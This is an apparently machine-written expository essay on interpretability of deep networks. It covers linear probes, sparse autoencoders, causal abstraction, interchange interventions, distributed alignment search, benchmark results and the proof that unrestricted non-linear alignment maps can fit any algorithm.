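# Causal and compositional structure in learned representations as a basis for explaining deep networks

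## What do cause, composition and explanation mean for a deep network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through long lists of numbers. Training, not a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network often works very well but is hard to explain, because the numbers between input and output have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to explain such networks, and much of their work rests on the hope that the intermediate numbers have causal and compositional structure. Causal structure would let an investigator identify which numbers caused an output. Compositional structure would mean that a small set of reusable parts, combined in different ways, accounts for many different inputs.

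The word "cause" can refer to a step in the network's computation or to a relation in the world that the network's data came from, and readers easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

### Activations, features and probes

A deep network computes in layers. The first layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the input x, the second computes another vector from the first, and so on until the last layer gives the output y. Each of these vectors is an activation. A language model, which predicts text piece by piece, computes an activation at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). A representation is an activation, or a re-description of it in other coordinates, that someone takes to carry information about the input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a representation as h = φ(a), where φ re-describes the activation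 a.

Re-description is necessary because the obvious unit, the single neuron (one number in the activation), is a poor one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Most current work therefore looks for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that researchers propose as one meaningful unit. A concept is a property that people can name, such as colour or sentiment. Experiments are needed to test whether a given feature encodes a given concept.

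The simplest such experiment is a linear probe. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input for the concept, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label from the activation. The weights define a direction in activation space. The probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is labelled. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was.

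Results like this motivate the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces. An early sign was that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender. Sharkey and colleagues state the hypothesis as two claims: adding the vectors of several concepts represents their combination, and the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the first claim as an equation in which the network's hidden state is the sum of one vector per concept.

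The claim that networks represent every feature as a single direction is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weaker claim that some features are linear has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity becomes testable only once its author specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. This seems right, and it also applies to the old word arithmetic, where one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in early tests but under 30% in a larger benchmark.

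If features are directions, a network can hold far more of them than it has neurons, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the possible number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even on the added condition that a linear function can read each feature back out. Researchers call this crowding superposition. It works as long as only a few features are active at once, and it is the reason for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rewrite each activation in terms of a large learned dictionary of directions:

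a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ + r

Here d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary's directions, s₁ to sₙ measure how strongly each is active (most are zero for any one input), and r is the remainder that the dictionary fails to capture. Most versions also add a constant vector. Training rewards a small remainder and few active directions. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, which omit the remainder. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the remainder is linearly predictable from the activation itself, so it is not just noise.

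### Causal models and the ladder of evidence

Probes and dictionaries describe what is in an activation, but describing what it does requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule that computes each from its direct causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small circuit that has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. B₂ is computed the same way from A₃ and A₄, and the output C from B₁ and B₂. When all four inputs are 0, B₁ and B₂ are both 1, so C is 1.

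An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Setting B₂ to 0 regardless of its inputs makes C become 0. This overrides the rule that normally computes B₂ but leaves every other rule in place. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in one actual case if something had been different. For example, in a case where all the inputs were 0 and the output was 1, the output would have been 0 if A₄ had been 1. The two ideas nearly coincide in a circuit this small, but they differ when there is chance or hidden variation. A drug trial can show that a medicine raises the recovery rate without showing whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway.

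The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions into a ladder whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

On the bottom rung, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and tests whether a representation h predicts the refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from the layer containing h, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses the information. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both h and the refusal, which would produce the same correlation.

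On the next rung, the researcher overwrites h with another value h′, lets the later layers run, and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the usual rate of refusal. The "do" marks a value that the researcher imposed. A change in the rate is causal evidence that intervening at this point alters refusal under the conditions tested. Other routes through the network may have the same effect, so this may not be the model's only refusal mechanism. The result also may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals.

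The top rung concerns a single event. If a jailbreak x₀ produced the representation h₀ and a harmful answer y₀, we can ask what change to h₀ would have made the network refuse the same prompt. The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues hold that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions, the middle rung of the causal ladder. A proper counterfactual takes three steps: infer the unobserved factors that shaped the actual run, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Overwriting an activation performs only the second step. This matters less for questions about raw activations than for questions about concepts. As *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out, treating a network as a causal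 model means studying a model in which every variable is observed. An experimenter can therefore answer a question about raw activations by rerunning the same prompt with the same random draws and overwriting the activations. A question about a concept, such as "What would the output have been had the request not registered as harmful?", has no answer until someone specifies which change in the activations amounts to that change in the concept.

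Researchers often word their claims as if their evidence came from a higher rung of the ladder than it does. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so they call these potential gaps rather than errors.

### Causes in the computation and causes in the world

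Everything on the ladder so far concerned steps inside a network, but the data have causes as well. A photograph looks as it does because of the animal in it, the light and the position of the camera. Researchers in a separate field, causal representation learning, try to recover such factors from the data. The factors are identifiable if the evidence determines them uniquely, up to harmless differences such as order and scale.

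*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* points out that the causal structure of a model "a priori has nothing to do with the one in the world". Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fingers are a cause of the network's output, because painting them out of the image makes the label "fish" less likely. But fingers do not make an animal a fish. The two appear together because anglers like to be photographed with their catch.

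Conversely, the same network could represent a real cause of how the picture looks without using it to compute the label. Suppose a probe on one of its layers can recover the shape of the animal's body, which is one such cause, while the label depends only on the fingers. Such unused information is a practical worry. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from the activations of the language model BERT and found, as Joshi and colleagues report, that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

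So an explanation of why the network output "fish" should mention the fingers. A biologist studying fish should ignore that explanation, but it would be a mistake to fault it for being bad biology.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation answers a why-question, and the question usually contains a contrast, stated or implied. "Why did the model refuse this request?" may mean "Why did it refuse rather than answer?" or "Why did it refuse this request and not the almost identical one before it?", and the two need different answers. The answer also has to use terms that the person asking knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a tradition that treats explaining primarily as communication, something one person does to further another's understanding.

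Accuracy alone is therefore not enough for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that a field guide may describe a bird perfectly without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about it. Deep networks are an extreme case because we already have a complete description of them. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls it something of a paradox that anyone with the weights can trace every multiplication that led to an output and still not learn whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. The post recommends accounts in higher-level terms that stay true to the low-level details. One way to get them is causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model and a network give matching results under corresponding interventions.

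The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, fits this work best. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation cites such a dependence and so answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. This requirement excludes facts that make no difference to the outcome. For example, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant, since he would not have become pregnant without them. Similarly, if a probe finds information that a network does not use, that information does not explain the network's output, since changing it would not change the output.

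Woodward's account also allows for explanations that hold only within limits. Hooke's law, by which the force of a spring is proportional to its extension, explains the spring's behaviour until the spring is stretched too far. A claim about a network may likewise hold for some prompts and interventions and fail for others, and a good explanation includes its range. Some philosophers deny that all explanation is causal, and count certain mathematical explanations in physics as exceptions. The interventionist view is unusually practical for networks because experimenters can often carry out interventions that would remain thought experiments elsewhere.

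An explanation can meet the reader's needs and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe the process that produced the output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the program's reasons. If that account is unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no account at all.

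An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet every highlight is arbitrary. Human ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility, and a test of faithfulness has to examine the network itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one such test from earlier work, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network had learned.

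Agreement between outputs is also too weak a standard. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations assume that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. This assumption fails even for arithmetic, since two programs can add the same three numbers in different orders and get the same total. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's internal steps. Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree, but there is no settled way to do this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

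### Why the two properties might matter

The principle of compositionality, which philosophers commonly credit to Gottlob Frege, is that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "A red square and a blue circle" has the same parts as "a blue square and a red circle" but a different meaning. A representation that only added up the four concept vectors would be identical for both phrases, because the sum doesn't record which color goes with which shape.

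When a representation has compositional structure, a small vocabulary can describe many things. Ten words for colours and ten for shapes describe a hundred coloured shapes, including combinations nobody has seen. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) tried to extract such a vocabulary from a network, as a set of variables that people could understand, and to build causal explanations on it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described single neurons by logical combinations of known concepts, which captured the neurons' behaviour more precisely than one-word labels could. Those descriptions also let people change the network's answer predictably by pasting a piece of one image into another, which is some evidence that the descriptions identified real causes within the network.

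Representations with both causal and compositional structure may support explanations that are faithful and short enough to understand. Causal structure lets us identify what made the difference to an output, and compositional structure lets us do so for many outputs with a few terms. This hypothesis could fail if an output's causes are so numerous and entangled that no short description covers them, or if the network does not use the parts that people can name.

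## How can one test whether a network computes by the same causal steps as an algorithm?

To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, an investigator has to change the network's intermediate steps and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Comparing outputs alone can't show this, since two programs can add three numbers in different orders and reach the same total. Causal abstraction makes the test of intermediate steps precise.

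Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the approach with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Their algorithm has one important intermediate variable, S:

S = x + y

output = S + z

For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If a network adds digits in this way, some part of it must play the role of S, and giving that part the value it has for (4, 5, 6) must change the network's answer on (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 12.

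### Matching interventions

The general definition needs two maps. The map τ turns a state of the network, meaning all its activations for one input, into values of the algorithm's variables. The map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The two match if, for every input b and every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(N[i](b)) = A[ω(i)](b)

Here N[i](b) is the network's state when it runs on input b under the intervention i, and A[ω(i)](b) is the algorithm's state when it runs on the same input under the corresponding intervention ω(i). Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same algorithm state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

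This condition, called an exact transformation, is too easy to meet on its own. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of two unrelated models, each with only one input that occurs and no permitted intervention except doing nothing. If τ maps every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other, the equation holds. A similar map works in the opposite direction, so each model would count as an abstraction of the other.

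Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of increasingly strict definitions, ending with constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction requires dividing the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for those the high-level model ignores. Each high-level variable's value may depend only on its own group. The choice of τ also determines ω, so one cannot pair interventions arbitrarily to make a bad match look good. Every high-level intervention must also have a low-level counterpart.

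For example, suppose a low-level model of an election has a variable for each of 99 voters. The high-level model groups the voters into three blocs of 33 and has variables only for each bloc's vote total and the winner. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc sets that bloc's total. Setting one person's vote has no high-level counterpart, since the total would still depend on the other 32. Adding votes into a total also makes sense only if two sets of votes with the same total have the same effects. The grouping requirement excludes some abstractions in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), which restates the theory in the language of category theory.

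Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small neural network that computes the equality circuit described earlier, in which the variable B₁ is 1 when the inputs A₁ and A₂ are equal. Two of the network's neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The pair therefore corresponds to B₁, and the map sets B₁ to 1 when the two neurons have the same value. The network's second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit and goes into the extra group. An algorithm can therefore be much simpler than a network and still be a correct abstraction of it.

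### Swapping values between inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues use interchange interventions to test whether part of a network plays the role of S. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the value of that part. Then they run the network on another input, the base, and paste the copied value in. They copy the value from a real run because most arbitrary values never occur when the network runs normally, and it would be unclear which value of S those stood for. The algorithm gives the value of S for the source, so the experimenter knows which value of S the copied value should represent. If the network's output matches the algorithm's output on the base with S set to that value, for every base and source, the part plays the role of S.

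Swapping activations between inputs is a much stricter test than probing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The language model BERT scored 88% on a hard test set, while an older type of network scored 46%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT reached its answers by first working out how matching phrases relate (such as "angry baker" and "baker"). They swapped activations among 1,000 sentence pairs, about a million swaps for each location, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. BERT had a substantial set for nearly every phrase in the algorithm, and the weaker network's sets were much smaller. Probes for the relation between the sentences' object phrases succeeded at nearly every location examined in BERT,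 but swaps succeeded at only a few, so at most of those locations the information was present but did not have the causal role that it has in the algorithm.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues swapped whole vectors, and other early work swapped groups of neurons. Both methods can miss a variable that the network does compute. For example, suppose a network for the three-digit sum has two hidden neurons, h₁ = S + z and h₂ = S − z, and outputs h₁. Its hidden state is (6, 0) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) for the source (4, 5, 6). The correct answer after swapping S is 12.

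| Part copied from the source | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | (15, 0) | 15 |
| Neuron h₂ | (6, 3) | 6 |
| Both neurons | (15, 3) | 15 |
| Component along the direction (1, 1) | (12, 6) | 12 |

The hidden state of this network is always S times (1, 1) plus z times (1, −1), so the network stores S along a diagonal direction that involves both neurons. An investigator who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not use S. The base state is 3·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1), and the source state is 9·(1, 1) + 6·(1, −1). Replacing the base state's first coefficient, 3, with the source state's, 9, gives 9·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1) = (12, 6), and the network outputs 12. The alignment map is the function that re-describes activations so that their parts match the algorithm's variables. Here it is S = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and z = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

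### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network nobody knows the formula for the hidden state, and there may be thousands of neurons instead of two. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the right directions from examples. It works as follows:

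1. Choose an activation, a variable of the algorithm such as S, and a number k of dimensions in which to look for it. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. The first k axes of the rotated space, written as the columns of a matrix U, span the candidate subspace.
2. Take a base and a source, and compute their activations h_b and h_s. Replace the part of h_b that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of h_s, which gives h′ = h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b).
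3. Let the rest of the network run from h′. Compare its output with the counterfactual label, which is the algorithm's output after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent (many small corrections) to bring the output closer to the label. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, then measure how often the swap gives the right output.

In the three-digit example, the difference h_s − h_b is (9, 3). Its component along (1, 1) is (6, 6), and adding this to the base state (6, 0) gives (12, 6), as before.

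Training needs many pairs because one pair can mislead. For this base and source, swapping along the direction (2, −1) also produces 12, by coincidence. With the source (4, 5, 3) the correct answer is still 12, but that direction gives 8.4. The choice of pairs also matters for telling algorithms apart. An algorithm that adds y and z first also predicts 12 for the original pair, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. With the source (4, 5, 8) it predicts 14, while the algorithm that computes S still predicts 12. No direction in this network passes the test for the subtotal y + z, because the two neurons depend on x and y only through their sum, so a swap cannot replace y while keeping x.

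The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set D of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b; U ← s) = A(b; S ← s)]

The sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in D. N(b; U ← s) is the network's output on b after the subspace receives its value from s, and A(b; S ← s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if not. Over all pairs of three-digit inputs, the direction (1, 1) scores 100%. Neuron h₁ scores 10%, because swapping it gives the right answer only when both inputs have the same z. Neuron h₂ scores 6.7%, because swapping it never changes the output, which is right only when both inputs have the same S. Even a useless swap scores above zero, and it can score about 50% on a yes-or-no task, so an accuracy is hard to interpret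 without the chance level.

In the original method, the experimenter has to pick k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the method for any invertible transformation, not just rotations, with a leftover subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related technique that instead trains the network to match a chosen algorithm.

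### Same or different?

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented the objects as random vectors and trained a small three-layer network, which answered perfectly even for objects it had never seen. They then used DAS to look for three algorithms in the network. The first is the natural one, which checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. The second computes only the equality of the left pair before the final step. The third carries forward the identity of the first object and leaves the rest of the computation to the final step.

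The algorithm with both equalities fitted best. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the one DAS learned reached 0.73. The left equality alone scored up to 0.99 in a larger network, as expected, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. The identity of the first object scored about 0.50 in the first layer. Accuracy for both equalities fell to between 0.51 and 0.67 in the second layer and to about chance in the third, so the comparison of pairs is visible only early in the network. The researchers reported the best of three training runs and measured accuracy on the pairs used to learn the rotation, so these figures are somewhat inflated, but not by enough to explain the gap between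 1.00 and 0.60.

Even with a perfect score, the subspace might hold the identities of both objects in a pair, because swapping those would also swap whether the objects were equal. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace for left equality, to see whether they could separate out the first object. They could not, as the IIA stayed at 0.50 to 0.51, so the network had reduced the pair to "same" or "different".

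The same check had the opposite result in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They tested an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, and it reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But inside the subspace for the relation between the words, a second rotation could isolate the identity of one word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was still storing the two words side by side in that layer and had not yet computed the relation between them. A high IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that a network has computed that variable, because the network may only have gathered the information needed to compute it.

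### Results for language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares DAS with other ways of finding variables on a common set of tasks. It uses four open language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one half of the benchmark, the researcher receives an algorithm and has to locate one of its variables in a model's activations. The benchmark includes only questions that the model answers correctly, so the scores describe only how models succeed.

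Such a test can separate two closely related variables, such as the position and the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The proposed algorithm finds the position and then looks up the letter. Suppose the answer to the base question is D, from options A to D, and the answer to the source question is R, the second of options Q to T. If the experimenter has found the position variable, swapping in its value from the source question should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question. If the experimenter has found the letter variable, the swap should make the model answer R.

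Besides DAS, the benchmark tests raw neurons, the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the whole activation vector. For neurons and SAE features, a mask learned using the algorithm's predictions selects which ones to swap. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers, with the best layer's result in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
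|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the correct option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS is ahead on average for every variable here, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions in activation space are generally better units than neurons. The SAE result is more surprising. Researchers developed SAEs because neurons seemed to be poor units, yet SAE features were no better than neurons for this purpose and often worse. Comparing SAEs with DAS is slightly unfair to SAEs, because DAS fits its directions to the algorithm while an SAE learns its dictionary without using the algorithm. Comparing SAE features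 with neurons is fairer, because the same kind of mask selected both. Still, an SAE can suggest features to someone who has no hypothesis, whereas DAS requires one.

To add 17 + 25, the school method carries a 1 into the tens column. If a network does the same, replacing its carry value with the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change its answer from 42 to 32. When this was tested, the results for Llama were weak, and for the smaller Gemma 2, every method performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear methods cannot find. A failed search does not show which explanation is correct.

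A public competition later in 2025 included an attempt to improve on DAS by adding non-linear functions to its training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team raised Llama's average score for the country of a city from 58% to 70%, and for the continent from 75% to 84%. The gain for the position of the correct option was small, from 77% to 81%, and there was no gain for the carried 1. The organisers warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model does not contain, so they want more checks before anyone treats the higher scores as better explanations.

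### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

Most of the scores in the table are well short of 100%, and a score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret. The algorithm might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it might be a misleading account of all of them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

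For one task, they returned to the three-number sum and fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to look for each number and each possible subtotal. Up to the fourth layer they could locate x, y and z separately, so no adding had happened yet. At the eleventh layer they could find only the total. In between, the subtotal x + y fitted better than x + z or y + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z while it is processing y. But none of the subtotals fitted perfectly. At the same layer, the network seemed to be at different stages of the sum for different inputs.

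A combined model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. It might use x + y as the subtotal for some inputs and y + z for others. For the remaining inputs, it can use a trivial algorithm that gives the total in one step. The trivial algorithm always passes, because swapping the total always swaps the answer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs that the combined model handles without the trivial algorithm. Raising one tends to lower the other.

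To build a combination, they test every pair of inputs under each algorithm. For each algorithm, they then collect the largest set of inputs they can find that keeps the IIA above a chosen threshold. They keep the best set, remove its inputs, and repeat. On a second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs at 100% faithfulness, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, single and combined models did equally well.

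Some of this gain is automatic, because the search starts from the best single algorithm and adds to it, so a combination can hardly do worse than its best member. The search also sorts inputs by how well they scored, and gives no rule for predicting which algorithm a new input will follow. The method does make a partial score easier to interpret, since a researcher can now say which inputs an algorithm explains. It would be a more convincing account of GPT-2 if the inputs in each group shared a feature that GPT-2 could be responding to.

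### What makes a computational explanation true

Suppose someone says that a network gets the right total because it adds x and y first. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that causal abstraction makes such a statement true. They treat a computational explanation as a causal explanation in Woodward's sense. An algorithm can be used to answer what-if questions about a network correctly if its predictions hold under every corresponding intervention, which causal abstraction guarantees. They allow the network to be re-described first, which they call a translation, because trained networks rarely keep one variable in one group of neurons. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable translation of the network. In the three-digit network, the translation is the rotation to the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1).

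The account also explains how part of a network can represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions from earlier philosophical work: the part carries information about a property, the network uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The component along (1, 1) meets all three because it varies with x + y, the output depends on it, and after the swap it has the value for a sum of 9 although the first two digits are still 1 and 2.

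The test depends on which translations count as "suitable". In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical object count as running almost any program. Requiring a causal match was supposed to prevent this, but Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. "The network adds x and y first" and "the network adds y and z first" would then both be true of the same network, and neither would tell us much.

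Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in which the match between two circuits seems to depend too heavily on the translation. One part of the real circuit compares A₁ with A₂, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part compares only A₃ with A₄, but a translation can define that comparison by combining the values of the two existing parts. The equality circuit then counts as an abstraction of the real one. To set the first comparison in the translated circuit, though, an experimenter has to fix one part of the real circuit and also rewrite the rule by which the other works. Many people would say the real circuit does not follow the two-step method at all.

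They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm but deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. They think any translation would do if we only wanted to control one system on a fixed set of inputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help with that. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear methods helped to predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

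This reply seems right about explanation, but it means that causal abstraction alone can no longer settle whether an algorithm explains a network, because the answer also depends on which translations we accept. Researchers usually accept only linear ones, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, so this restriction would rule out some genuine mechanisms along with the contrived ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task, but they do not say how to find it.

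## When does a causal test give a false explanation?

A network can pass an interchange intervention test for an algorithm it does not use, because a flexible enough alignment map can supply structure the network lacks.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it if the alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations. The proof needs five assumptions:

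1. One could number the possible inputs in a list, as with strings of text or digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has activations that lead to it.
4. The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
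5. The network answers correctly on the task.

Real language models come close to meeting these conditions. The small network for adding three digits in the previous section does not, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden state.

A causal test can give a false explanation even when a layer keeps all of its input. Suppose a layer holds x, y and z in three separate neurons, and the rest of the network outputs their total. We can re-describe the layer as (x + y, y, z). Swapping the first coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives (9, 2, 3). Converting back to neurons gives (7, 2, 3), and the network outputs 12, as it should if it adds x and y first. But we can equally re-describe the layer as (x, y + z, z). Swapping the second coordinate from the same source gives (1, 11, 3), which converts back to (1, 8, 3), and the output is again 12, as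 it should be if the network adds y and z first. Both descriptions pass the test for every pair of inputs, although the layer has not added anything, because the re-description does the addition and converting back to neurons undoes it.

The general proof uses a lookup table in place of addition. No two inputs share an activation, so the map can redescribe each activation as a set of numbers, with one holding the value of the algorithm's variable and the others holding everything else about the input. A swap then combines the variable's value from one input with the other numbers from another input. The map has to turn this combination back into an activation. Since the network may never produce the combination in normal use, the proof can pair it with any unused activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Repeating this layer by layer covers the whole algorithm. Such a map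 contains the algorithm's full table of answers, so its success gives no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to learn from examples, so they trained some. They used small reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps, and started with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched. With rotations, the scores for the equality variables fell in the deepest layer, as in the original experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS). With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, where chance is about 50%, even when the network being studied was untrained and had random weights. One algorithm, which carries forward the identity of the first object, stayed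 at about 50% with every kind of map. The network did contain this identity, but further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to extract it.

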